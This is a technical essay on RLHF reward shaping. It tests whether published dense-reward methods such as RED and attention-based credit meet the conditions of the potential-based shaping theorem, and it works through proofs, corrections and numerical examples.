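# Do dense-reward schemes for RLHF keep the optimal policy? Checking the published claims

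## The guarantee the papers invoke and what it requires

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that people prefer. Annotators compare pairs of answers, engineers fit a separate reward model to those comparisons, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The reward model gives each whole answer a single score, which does not show which words contributed to it.

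Since 2024 several groups of researchers have proposed splitting that score so that every token (a word or a piece of a word) gets its own share. A model trained on the shares might learn to behave differently from one trained on the score. To address this, most of these researchers cite a 1999 theorem about "potential-based reward shaping", under which certain additions to a reward leave the best behaviour unchanged. The theorem has conditions, and for text there is a fairly quick way to check whether a scheme meets them.

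### Writing as a sequence of choices

The theorem is about decision processes, so applying it to text generation requires describing generation as one. In the *token-level decision process*, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. For a prompt x and a response y with tokens y₁, …, yₙ, the process starts in s₀ = x, and after t tokens it is in sₜ, the prompt followed by y₁ to yₜ. Appending the chosen token gives the next state, with no randomness. Generation stops at a special end token or at a length limit. A *policy* gives every possible next token a probability in each state, as a language model does. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) sets the problem up this way, and later papers use much the same description.

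Two features distinguish this process from a maze or a board game, and both matter for the theorem. First, the states form a tree. Each state contains its own history, so exactly one path leads to it, and no path returns to a state it has left. Second, each finished response is a separate end point, so there are as many end points as there are possible responses.

The *sequence-level reward* r(x,y) is the one score that the reward model gives to the finished response. It arrives at the last token, and every earlier token earns zero. Most trainers also subtract a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving away from a reference model, which is usually the language model as it stood before this stage of training. At token t the penalty is

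β · log[π(yₜ|sₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ|sₜ₋₁)],

where π is the current policy, π_ref the reference, and β a number that sets how strict the penalty is. It discourages the model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well.

The penalty gives every token some reward, but it only measures distance from the reference. As Chan and colleagues point out, it contains no information about how to raise the score. All of that information comes at the end token. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, give the example of a prompt that asks whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The response begins with "Yes", and the reward model scores it 0.8. They think the "Yes" matters most to the score, yet the 0.8 goes to the end token and the "Yes" gets none of it.

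The simplest policy-gradient method, which raises the probability of actions in proportion to the reward of the whole episode, would push up all the tokens of that response by the same 0.8, filler included. Good and bad responses contain filler about equally, so the effect on it averages out over many sampled responses, but the updates are noisy in the meantime. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common choice in RLHF, adds a second network, the *critic*, which predicts from each prefix how much reward is still to come. Training then has to carry information from the end token back to the first word. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists slow convergence, high-variance gradients and unstable training among the consequences.

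A *dense reward*, one that arrives at many or all tokens, is therefore appealing. The usual way to get one in RLHF is *redistribution*, which splits r(x,y) into token rewards that add up to it.

### The theorem

Adding intermediate rewards is an old technique that can fail in a well-known way. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding toward a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around the starting point. A language model can't loop like this because no state recurs in text generation, but if it gets a bonus for each polite phrase and nothing offsets that bonus, its responses fill up with polite phrases.

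Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the additions that avoid this. Choose a *potential* Φ, a fixed function that gives each state one number. Whenever action a takes the process from state s to state s', add

F(s,a,s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the original reward. Here γ is the discount factor, a number no larger than 1 that shrinks a reward for every step of delay; work on language models mostly sets it to 1. This is *potential-based shaping*. Every policy that is optimal under the new reward is also optimal under the original one, and vice versa, a property that goes by the name of *policy invariance*.

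For episodes that end, the proof is a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Take a response of three tokens. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so it cancels. For n tokens, this leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) derives for finite episodes in general. If Φ is zero at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no action can affect it because s₀ is the prompt. All responses to a prompt gain or lose the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Starting the sum at a later state s leaves −Φ(s), which is the same for every continuation, so the ranking also holds from the middle of a response onward.

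The same sum shows how shaping changes value estimates. Let V(s) be the expected total reward from state s under some policy, and Q(s,a) the expected total after taking action a there first. Shaping turns them into V(s) − Φ(s) and Q(s,a) − Φ(s). Klassen notes that this holds for any policy, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too. The *advantage* Q − V measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same state. Φ cancels in this difference, so the advantage is the same with and without shaping. Li and colleagues rely on this in their appendix to *RED*, since PPO's updates depend on advantages.

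Shaping does change how a learner reaches the optimal policy. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues, 2014) describes shaped learners as converging to the same optimal policy, but with different value functions and different behaviour during learning. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) cites a proof that shaping is equivalent to starting the value estimates at Φ when the learner stores its values in a table. If a designer knew the optimal values and used them as Φ, the values left to learn would all be zero.

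Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which is why later authors call the potential form both necessary and sufficient. It is necessary in the sense that, for any shaping reward without this form, someone can construct transitions and original rewards for which the shaping changes the optimal policy. A scheme that fails the check therefore loses the guarantee, but it may still preserve the optimal policy in the particular process at hand.

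### Four conditions

All the conditions reduce to two requirements for the cancellation to work. The number added on arriving at a state must equal the number subtracted on leaving it, and the policy must not be able to affect what remains.

Φ has to depend on the state alone. In text generation the state is the entire prefix, so Φ may be any function of the prompt and the tokens so far, but it may not depend on tokens still to come. Murphy mentions an extension in which the potential also depends on the action, with F = γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a). Summing the shaping terms then leaves −Φ(s₀,a₀), which depends on the first action, so anyone using this version has to add the potential back when choosing actions.

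The original theorem requires a fixed Φ. Later literature relaxes this requirement, and Grześ remarks that learning can also work with potentials that change over time, under mild conditions. Even then, the potential of a state must stay the same between the agent's arrival and departure.

The shaping has to use the same discount as the learner. If the training algorithm discounts with γ below 1 but the designer adds plain differences Φ(s') − Φ(s), the potential of each intermediate state leaves a term proportional to 1 − γ in the return, and these terms depend on which path the response took.

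And the potential has to be zero at the end of an episode. This one is easy to overlook, because the usual undiscounted form of the theorem has a single absorbing state where everything finishes. Grześ gives a counterexample with two end states. One exit pays 0 and leads to an end state with potential 1000; the other pays 100 and leads to an end state with potential 10. The state before them has potential 0. At γ = 1 the shaped rewards are 1000 and 110, so the learner prefers the worthless exit, and the reversal happens for every γ above 10/99. In text every response is its own end state, so a potential that varies across finished responses is simply a second reward on top of r(x,y). (With γ = 1, any constant shared by all responses would do as well as zero.)

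### With the KL penalty

The 1999 theorem covers rewards that are fixed functions of states and actions. The KL penalty depends on the policy itself, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. RLHF therefore needs a separate argument, which gives a stricter result.

For a prompt x, the trainer maximizes the average over responses of r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], where π(y|x) is the probability of the whole response. Li and colleagues restate the known solution in the *RED* appendix:

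π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the formula for r(x,y) and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π∗. This divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So π∗ is the only optimum, and it spreads probability over many responses instead of always giving the best one.

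Adding a constant b(x) that depends only on the prompt to the reward multiplies every numerator and Z(x) by exp(b(x)/β). This factor cancels, so the optimal policy doesn't change. Potential-based shaping with a zero end potential also preserves the optimal policy, because it adds just such a constant, −Φ(x). Multiplying the reward by k does change the optimal policy, because it has the same effect as dividing β by k. For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference, with scores 1 and 0, and β = 1. The optimal policy gives the better response 73% of the time. If both scores are doubled, it does so 88% of the time. Without a KL penalty, doubling the scores wouldn't change the optimal policy, which would give the better response every time in either case.

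Under a KL penalty with a fixed reference and β, changing the reward keeps the optimal policy if and only if it changes every response's total by the same amount for a given prompt. No other change works because, if r and r' have the same π∗, taking logarithms gives r'(x,y) − r(x,y) = β log[Z'(x)/Z(x)], which does not depend on y.

### What "unchanged" can mean

The claim that a dense reward preserves the optimal policy may refer to any of three properties, and papers often switch between them within a paragraph.

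A reward change has the *potential-difference form* if, at every token, the new reward minus the old one equals γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state that is zero at the end. Everything above follows from this condition, including that the two rewards give equal advantages in every state and for every policy.

*Equal totals* means that the token rewards for a finished response add up to r(x,y), plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The rewards can be distributed along the response in any way. When γ = 1, every policy's expected total therefore shifts by the same constant, with or without the KL penalty, so the best policy stays the best, even among only the policies a given network can represent. The potential-difference form implies equal totals when γ = 1, but the converse is false.

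Whether a dense reward leaves the *expected policy gradient unchanged* depends on the training algorithm as well as the reward. The gradient is unchanged when the average update the algorithm computes from the dense reward equals the one it would compute from the original. If the algorithm weights each token by the total reward for the whole response, equal totals are sufficient. Actor-critic methods such as PPO instead use each token's *reward-to-go*, the sum of rewards from that token onward, and leave out earlier rewards on the assumption that the token cannot have influenced them. Potential-based shaping still preserves the expected gradient in this case, because it shifts the reward-to-go in state s by −Φ(s) for every action, and a shift that is the same for every action does not change the average update. This holds for exact values, but a learned critic has errors, and shaping may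 well change them. Equal totals alone do not guarantee an unchanged gradient under reward-to-go, because if the credit for an early token depends on later tokens, the algorithm leaves out that credit when it computes the updates for those later tokens.

A dense reward can therefore have the right optimal policy in theory, while the usual algorithm, run on that reward, moves toward a different policy. For people who train models, this is probably the distinction that matters.

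### A test for token rewards

For text, there is a way to show that a reward has the potential-difference form without guessing a potential. A token reward is a *prefix-computable credit* if one can calculate it without seeing later tokens.

Let c₁, …, cₙ be prefix-computable credits that add up to r(x,y) on every response, let them replace the sequence-level reward, and set γ = 1. Define Φ(sₜ) = c₁ + … + cₜ, the credit paid so far, with Φ(s₀) = 0, and reset Φ to zero when the response ends. At any token before the last, the original reward is zero and the new one is cₜ, so the difference is cₜ, which equals Φ(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁). At the last token the original reward is r(x,y) and the new one is cₙ. Because the totals match,

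cₙ − r(x,y) = −(c₁ + … + cₙ₋₁) = 0 − Φ(sₙ₋₁).

Every step has the required form. If the totals exceed r(x,y) by a constant b(x) that depends only on the prompt, the same argument holds after subtracting b(x) from Φ at the prompt and at every unfinished prefix.

This works because text generation forms a tree, in which only one path leads to each prefix. The credit given so far is a function of the state only if the state determines the path that led to it. In a maze, two routes to the same square may give different amounts of credit, in which case no single number can be assigned to the square.

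The converse also holds. If a dense reward has the potential-difference form, its credit at each token before the last is Φ(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁), which depends only on the prefix, and its totals match the original reward's up to −Φ(x). So in undiscounted text generation, the potential-difference form is equivalent to two conditions that a reader can check directly: equal totals, and credits that do not depend on later tokens. Even a scheme that adds 5 points for every comma and subtracts them all at the last token meets both conditions, though nobody would expect it to help.

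Credits computed from later tokens generally have no potential. In another example with invented numbers, a response starts with token A and continues with either B or C. An attribution method applied to the finished response gives A a credit of 0.8 in "A B" and 0.1 in "A C". A potential would have to satisfy both Φ(A) − Φ(x) = 0.8 and Φ(A) − Φ(x) = 0.1, which is impossible. Correcting the totals at the last token does not help, because the contradiction arises at the first. The exception is a method whose formula includes later tokens but returns the same credit whatever they are.

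Defining Φ as the running sum of credits within each response does not solve this problem. The sum telescopes along any one response, but its value after A is 0.8 in one response and 0.1 in the other, although the state is the same. Φ would therefore depend on the response and not only on the state, so the theorem does not apply.

### Who makes the claim

Chan and colleagues divide the score according to the reward model's attention weights, in a method called ABC. In their abstract, they describe it as "equivalent to potential-based reward shaping, ensuring that the optimal policy remains unchanged". In their formal proposition, they claim only that a policy that is optimal for the dense reward is also optimal for the original, not the converse.

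In *RED*, by Li and colleagues, each token's reward is the change it causes in the reward model's score. Under the heading "Unchanged Optimal Policy", the paper gives two justifications for the same conclusion. The first is that the token rewards add up to the original reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. This builds on a result from the 2019 paper on RUDDER, an earlier redistribution method, that processes with equal expected returns have the same optimal policies. The second is that the reward is a shaped reward whose potential is the reward model's score for the prefix.

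*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (Koo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest version. Its Proposition 1 covers every reward built from an additive feature attribution method, which explains a model's output as a sum of contributions from its inputs. The paper says that any such reward "follows a potential-based shaping function".

Cao and colleagues, who use Shapley values from game theory, state policy invariance in both directions as a theorem. At the start of their appendix, they give the potential-based form and say that the difference between the two rewards must have it. But their proof never produces a potential. It shows only that the two rewards have equal totals on every response, and they infer invariance from that.

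*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) makes a different kind of claim because it has no reward-model score to divide. It describes the log-probabilities of a model that has learned from demonstrations as "a shaped version of the task reward", with the same optimal policies. It infers this task reward from the model itself.

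## Score differences between prefixes: a construction that passes

RED needs no new network. A reward model is usually a language model with a small output layer, the *head*, on top. The network computes a vector at every token, and the head turns the last token's vector into the response's score. Li and colleagues also apply the head to the vectors at earlier tokens, which gives every prefix of the response a score. Each token's reward is the change in score when that token is added.

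### The construction

Write R(sₜ) for the head's output after t tokens. R(s₀) is the score of the prompt with an empty response, and R(sₙ) is the ordinary sequence-level reward r(x,y). Token t receives the difference

dₜ = R(sₜ) − R(sₜ₋₁).

Li and colleagues then mix these differences with the original reward, using a weight β_c between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the β of the KL penalty). Every token gets β_c·dₜ, and the last token also gets (1 − β_c)·r(x,y). At β_c = 0 this is ordinary RLHF. They set β_c to 1 in their main experiments, except for summarization with LLaMA3 and Qwen2.5, where they use 0.5.

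The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, so the response as a whole earns

β_c·[R(sₙ) − R(s₀)] + (1 − β_c)·R(sₙ) = r(x,y) − β_c·R(s₀).

Here is a three-token response with invented scores:

| | Prompt | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix score | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | |
| Ordinary reward | | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| RED, β_c = 1 | | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
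| RED, β_c = 0.5 | | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.55 | 0.7 |

RED's totals equal 0.8 minus β_c times the prompt's score. For any other response to this prompt, the totals would equal that response's score minus the same amount.

The LLaMA and Qwen models that Li and colleagues use read from left to right. The vector at token t therefore contains no information about later tokens, and one pass over the finished response gives every prefix score. A bidirectional network such as DeBERTa mixes later tokens into every vector, so an engineer would have to run it separately on each prefix.

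The subtraction also has to start within the prompt. In the published pseudocode, the list of scores covers both the prompt and the response, and the code puts a zero in the first position, which belongs to the prompt. If someone removed the prompt before subtracting, that zero would fall on the first response token instead. The total would then be r(x,y) − β_c·R(s₁), and the policy could raise it by opening with a low-scoring token.

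Li and colleagues reuse the reward model's existing head in RED and list the absence of extra training among its advantages. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment (Zhang, 2026), describes RED as a lightweight probe trained by linear regression on the reward model's internal vectors, which does not match the paper. The difference matters because a probe fitted to predict each token's contribution would generally produce numbers that add up to the score only approximately.

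### The potential and its zero

RED's credits do not depend on later tokens, and they add up to the original score minus a constant for the prompt. A potential must therefore exist, and it is easy to write down:

Φ(sₜ) = β_c·R(sₜ) for every unfinished prefix, and Φ(sₙ) = 0 for the finished response.

Before the last token, the ordinary reward is zero and RED pays β_c·[R(sₜ) − R(sₜ₋₁)], which is Φ(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁). At the last token RED pays

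β_c·[R(sₙ) − R(sₙ₋₁)] + (1 − β_c)·R(sₙ) = R(sₙ) − β_c·R(sₙ₋₁).

The ordinary reward there is R(sₙ), so the difference is −β_c·R(sₙ₋₁), or 0 − Φ(sₙ₋₁). RED is exact potential-based shaping at γ = 1, the discount Li and colleagues use in training. The optimal policy stays the same for every β_c, with or without a KL penalty, as long as nothing clips the token rewards afterwards.

Li and colleagues name the prefix score as the potential but do not add that it drops to zero at the end. Taken literally, their description gives a different reward. Shaping is an addition to the original reward, which already pays r(x,y) at the last token. If the finished response kept a potential of β_c·r(x,y), the total would be

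r(x,y) + β_c·r(x,y) − β_c·R(s₀) = (1 + β_c)·r(x,y) − β_c·R(s₀).

At β_c = 1 this counts the final score twice, and the response in the table would earn 1.4 instead of 0.6. Doubling the scores is harmless without a KL penalty, but with one it has the same effect as halving β, so the trained model would drift further from the reference than the engineer intended.

RED's code handles this correctly, although the description is incomplete. At β_c = 1, the code uses the score differences as rewards in place of the final score rather than adding them to it, and this replacement sets the final potential to zero.

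An older paper, *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (Bahdanau, Brakel and colleagues, 2016), trains a machine translation network on task scores such as BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation. A score given only at the last word left the critic very little to learn from, so the paper scores every prefix and uses the differences between successive scores as rewards. The potential is the prefix score for an incomplete sequence and is explicitly set to 0 for a complete one. RED is essentially this construction with a learned reward model as the scorer, plus the mixing weight.

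### Why the advantages do not change

The appendix to *RED* has a short proof that shaping leaves advantages alone. Let r(s,a) be the original reward for one step and r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) the shaped one. For any policy, the shaped value is V′(s) = V(s) − Φ(s). In text the chosen token fixes the next state s′, so the advantage is A(s,a) = r(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s). Putting in the shaped quantities gives

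A′(s,a) = [r(s,a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)]

= r(s,a) + γV(s′) − V(s) = A(s,a).

The proof tacitly assumes that Φ is 0 at the end of a response. A finished response has no future rewards, so V and V′ are both 0 there, and V′ = V − Φ can hold only if Φ is also 0.

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues had already proved the same identity in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). The exact advantages that PPO tries to estimate are the same with or without RED, so RED cannot change which answers training targets. If RED produces a better model, it must be because it makes the advantages easier to estimate from limited samples with an imperfect critic.

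The estimation formula from that 2015 paper, known as GAE, shows how this could happen. It starts from the critic's error at each step. With γ = 1 and U(s) for the critic's prediction, the error at token t is

δₜ = rₜ + U(sₜ) − U(sₜ₋₁).

The estimated advantage of a token is its own error plus the later errors weighted by λ, λ², λ³ and so on. Schulman and colleagues show that an inaccurate critic adds no bias at λ = 1. They also show that a smaller λ reduces noise but allows the critic's mistakes to bias the estimate. Li and colleagues use λ = 0.95.

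With RED's rewards, the error becomes

δₜ = rₜ + Φ(sₜ) − Φ(sₜ₋₁) + U(sₜ) − U(sₜ₋₁),

where rₜ is still the ordinary reward. Ordinary PPO would compute exactly this number if its critic predicted U(s) + Φ(s). So RED amounts to handing the critic the prefix score as a first guess and letting it learn the correction. Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved the corresponding result for learners that store their values in a table.

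The critic's initial predictions can matter a lot early in training. Suppose the critic still predicts 0 everywhere and a response has 200 tokens. Its first token raises the prefix score from 0.2 to 0.7, and the final score is 0.8 (invented numbers again, with β_c = 1 and no KL penalty). Under the ordinary reward, the first token's estimated advantage is 0.95¹⁹⁹ × 0.8, about 0.00003. Under RED, it is 0.5 plus the weighted later changes in score. At λ = 1, the two estimates would be 0.8 and 0.6. That gap of 0.2 would be the same for every possible first token, so it would not favour any of them.

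RED should have no effect on some algorithms, including REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) in its usual form. RLOO samples several responses to each prompt and weights every token of a response by that response's total reward minus the average total of the others. RED lowers all totals for a prompt by the same β_c·R(s₀), which cancels in the subtraction, so the updates are the same with or without RED. Yet Li and colleagues report different scores for RLOO with and without RED. Presumably their version uses the token rewards in some other way, or the difference is noise between runs.

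To test the effect of the prompt's score, Li and colleagues tried a variant that spreads R(s₀) evenly over the tokens, so that the total equals r(x,y) again. This variant no longer has the potential form, because each token's share is R(s₀)/n and n is unknown until the response ends. The credit for an early token therefore depends on the response's final length. Adding R(s₀) to the first token would have restored the total and kept the potential form. The variant scored lower than RED, but it differs from RED in more than the prompt term.

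### Two corrections

RED's rewards are Markovian, although Li and colleagues write that they violate the Markov property because dₜ depends on the previous state as well as the current one. A *Markovian* reward may depend on the current transition, which includes both the state it leaves and the state it reaches, but not on how the process got there. The rewards in the 1999 theorem have this form, F(s,a,s′). In text, sₜ also contains sₜ₋₁, so the current prefix alone determines dₜ. Li and colleagues are also wrong to say in their introduction that the rewards depend on the complete sequence, because nothing written after token t can change dₜ.

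Because of the mislabelling, Li and colleagues place RED in RUDDER's framework, where rewards may depend on the whole history. The RUDDER result requires equal expected returns, but RED's returns differ from the original returns by the prompt term. They acknowledge this and add a separate argument that a term depending only on the prompt cannot change the optimal policy. That argument is sound, but RED also leaves advantages unchanged, which is a stronger property. The label also conflicts with their appeal to shaping, since a reward that really varied with the rest of the response would have no potential function.

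The other mistake is in an appendix derivation that connects RED to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Li and colleagues take the formula for the optimal policy over whole responses and apply it to single tokens (their equation 12):

π(yₜ|sₜ₋₁) = π_ref(yₜ|sₜ₋₁) · exp(dₜ/β) / Zₜ.

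This policy is short-sighted. It takes account of the immediate change in score and ignores what the token makes possible later. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the correct relation, which for RED's rewards at β_c = 1 reads

π∗(yₜ|sₜ₋₁) = π_ref(yₜ|sₜ₋₁) · exp([dₜ + V∗(sₜ) − V∗(sₜ₋₁)]/β).

V∗(s) is the optimal value from s onward, with the KL penalty included, and it is zero for a finished response.

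An invented example shows how much the formulas can differ. Responses have two tokens, first A or B and then C or D, the reference chooses each with probability one half, and β = 1. The prompt scores 0, the prefix A scores 1 and the prefix B scores 0. Of the finished responses, BC scores 2 and the other three score 0. The short-sighted formula starts with A 73% of the time, because A raises the prefix score. The true optimum starts with A only 19% of the time, because the only finished response that scores above 0 starts with B. In general the formulas agree at a given prefix only when V∗(sₜ) is the same for every possible next token.

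The normalizers Zₜ make the probabilities add up to one. Li and colleagues write them as functions of the prompt alone and drop them when comparing the preferred response with the rejected one. But each Zₜ is a sum over the tokens that could follow a particular prefix, so the normalizers need not cancel once the two responses diverge. In the example, Z₂ is 4.19 after B and 0.37 after A. BC scores 2 and AC scores 0, so the standard preference model predicts that people choose BC over AC 88% of the time. The short-sighted formula without its normalizers predicts 39%.

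Rafailov and colleagues do not have this problem. When they sum their relation over a response, the value terms cancel except for V∗(s₀), which both responses share because they answer the same prompt. Li and colleagues' conclusion that RED and DPO have the same optimal policy for the same underlying reward is therefore still true. It already follows from the formula for whole responses, and the shaping proof does not depend on the faulty derivation.

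### A valid potential can be a poor guide

None of these proofs requires the prefix scores to be meaningful. RED would keep the optimal policy even if the head gave each unfinished prefix a random number, as long as it always gave the same prefix the same number.

Whether RED helps is a separate question, which depends on how well the prefix scores predict the final reward. If the potential equals the policy's own value function, each token's reward is, on average, its advantage, and the critic has nothing left to learn. So at β_c = 1, the ideal score for a prefix is the average reward of the responses the policy would write from it.

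Engineers fit reward models to comparisons of finished responses, so there is no particular reason to expect the models to provide such forecasts. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) contains a theorem that this training allows a model to assign arbitrary scores to partial responses. Measurements of whether models do this in practice have so far been mixed.

*TreeBoN* (2024) tracked a LLaMA3-based reward model's scores sentence by sentence on 100 prompts and called the partial scores "chaotic and not accurate". A response with a low score halfway through could still finish with a very high one. *InCo-DPO* (2025) used another reward model to score the first 100 tokens of responses and then the full responses, and found an encouraging correlation of 0.81. However, some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical and raised the correlation.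 The figure also seems to pool different prompts, so part of it may only reflect that some prompts get better answers than others. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports correlations that rise steadily along the response, as expected, since a late prefix is nearly the whole text. The correlations are weakest for early prefixes, where a good forecast would be most useful.

Where a prefix ends also seems to matter. According to *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (2024), reward models remain accurate on semantically complete segments and approximate a value function on them. RED also assigns rewards to the tokens in between, including those that leave a sentence unfinished.

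GAE reduces the damage somewhat. When RED's rewards are used with λ = 0.95, the prefix score right after a token enters that token's advantage estimate with a weight of only 5%, because the next step subtracts the other 95%. In effect, RED compares the score before the token with a weighted average of the scores that follow, mostly over the next few dozen tokens. Errors that fluctuate from token to token largely average out, which may be part of why RED was robust to the random noise Li and colleagues added to its token rewards. A persistent error, such as the head overrating every response that opens with a compliment, does not average out, so early training will favour compliments until the critic learns to correct for it.

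Li and colleagues asked 20 annotators to check the quality of the token rewards, and the annotators judged 97% of the reward sequences reasonable. But they assessed whether the most important words stood out, which doesn't establish that the scores accurately predict how the response will end.

Better potentials are possible. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) describes how to retrain reward models on partial responses so that partial and full scores agree, using a conventional reward model as a reference to keep the retrained model close to human preferences. An engineer could use such a model for the prefix scores in RED and keep the original reward model for the final score. The optimal policy would stay the same, because the potential doesn't have to come from the same network as the reward. Replacing the final score as well would change the training objective.

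## Attention weights as token rewards: where the proof fails

Attention Based Credit (ABC), the method of Chan and colleagues, also takes its token rewards from inside the reward model. It divides the final score among the tokens once the response is finished, rather than scoring every prefix as RED does. Chan and colleagues offer a short proof that this is potential-based shaping, but their potential depends on tokens that the policy has not yet generated.

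### From attention to token rewards

The language model and the reward model are both transformers, which update a vector for each token layer by layer. In an attention step, the new vector is a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens in view. The weight on token i is proportional to exp(q·kᵢ/√d), where q is the *query* vector of the token being updated, kᵢ is the *key* vector of token i, and d is the dimension of these vectors. The weights are positive and add up to one. Each layer runs several of these steps in parallel, in units called *heads*.

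The reward model computes its score from the last token's vector, so Chan and colleagues use the attention weights that the last token gives each token in the last layer. They average these weights over the heads and rescale them to sum to one over the response, excluding the prompt. Token t's share of the score is αₜ·r(x,y), where αₜ is its rescaled weight. The reward model already computes the attention weights when it scores a response, which is why the paper's title calls the dense reward free. Ferret, Marinier and colleagues had earlier used attention to assign credit in *Self-Attentional Credit Assignment for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, but their method trains a separate network to do so.

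Chan and colleagues give two formulas for paying out the shares. In the *additive form* (their equation 7), each token gets its share on top of the ordinary reward:

αₜ·r(x,y) + ordinary reward at token t.

The *mixed form* (equation 8) is a weighted average of the two:

w·αₜ·r(x,y) + (1 − w)·ordinary reward at token t.

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. (The paper calls it β, but it is unrelated to the β of the KL penalty.) The proof covers the additive form, but in the experiments each response's token rewards add up to its score, as they do in the mixed form.

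A small example with invented numbers is enough to test the proof. Every response starts with token A and ends with either c or d. "A c" scores 1.0, with attention weights of 0.9 on A and 0.1 on c. "A d" scores 0.8, with weights of 0.25 on A and 0.75 on d.

| | A, before c | c | Total | A, before d | d | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Attention share | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
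| Additive form | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Mixed form, w = 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

At w = 1 the mixed form pays exactly the attention shares.

### The proof of Proposition 3.1

To show that a policy that is optimal for the additive reward is also optimal for the ordinary one, Chan and colleagues appeal to the 1999 theorem. They only have to find a potential Φ whose differences equal the added shares:

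Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = αₜ·r_C,

where r_C is their symbol for the score of the completed response. They choose

Φ(sₜ) = r_C·(α₁ + … + αₜ),

which is the score times the attention summed so far. Each new token adds one term to the sum, so the difference comes out right, and the proof ends there.

The same steps would show that any token reward preserves the optimal policy. Suppose a designer gives 5 points for every comma. Let Φ be 5 times the number of commas so far. It depends only on the state, rises by 5 at each comma, and stays the same at every other token. By the reasoning above, the bonus does not change the optimal policy, yet a model trained with it would fill its answers with commas.

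The argument omits the condition that the potential must be zero at the end of a response. *TACO* (2026), a paper on training models to use tools, includes this condition in its statement of the theorem. ABC's potential for a finished response is r_C times the full attention, which equals the score, so the additive form adds the score a second time. This doesn't change the optimal policy when there is no KL penalty, but the comma bonus changes it with or without one.

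The other gap is more serious. In the example, the proof's formula gives state A a potential of 0.9 if the response ends with c and 0.2 if it ends with d. The theorem requires each state to have a single potential, so it does not apply.

Later tokens affect an earlier token's share in three ways. They change the score, they change which token is last, and therefore which query sets the weights, and they increase the number of tokens the weights are divided among. This also happens in a left-to-right reward model, because the query still changes even though the earlier token's key stays the same.

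The problem extends beyond the invented numbers. Because attention weights are positive, every share has the same sign as the final score. If the same opening can lead to one response with a positive score and another with a negative score, its first token gets a positive share in the first and a negative share in the second, and no potential can match both. This can happen in one of Chan and colleagues' own tasks, in which they train GPT-2 to write favourable film reviews. The reward is a classifier's output for "positive" minus its output for "negative", which is above zero for praise and below zero for complaints, and many reviews of either kind could open with "The film". Chan and colleagues list the shared sign as a limitation of ABC, but they add that Proposition 3.1 still holds.

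### If the policy's own completion defines the score

The paper's notation can also be read in a way that makes Φ a function of the state. Equation 5 defines r_C as the score of the response that the policy would write from the new state s′. Chan and colleagues note that this response is fixed if the policy decodes greedily, always choosing the most probable next token. For a given policy, each state then has one predicted completion, with one score and one set of attention weights.

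Now the equation for Φ fails instead. Suppose c is the policy's most likely token after A. The predicted completion is "A c", so Φ(A) is 0.9. If the policy generates c, the potential rises by 0.1, from 0.9 to 1.0, which matches c's share. If it generates d, the potential falls by 0.1, from 0.9 to 0.8, but d's share is 0.6. The equation is guaranteed only for the greedy token, because that token leaves the predicted completion unchanged. Any other token changes the prediction, and with it the credit for everything already written. To check whether a policy is optimal, we have to compare its choices with the alternatives, and the equation can fail for those.

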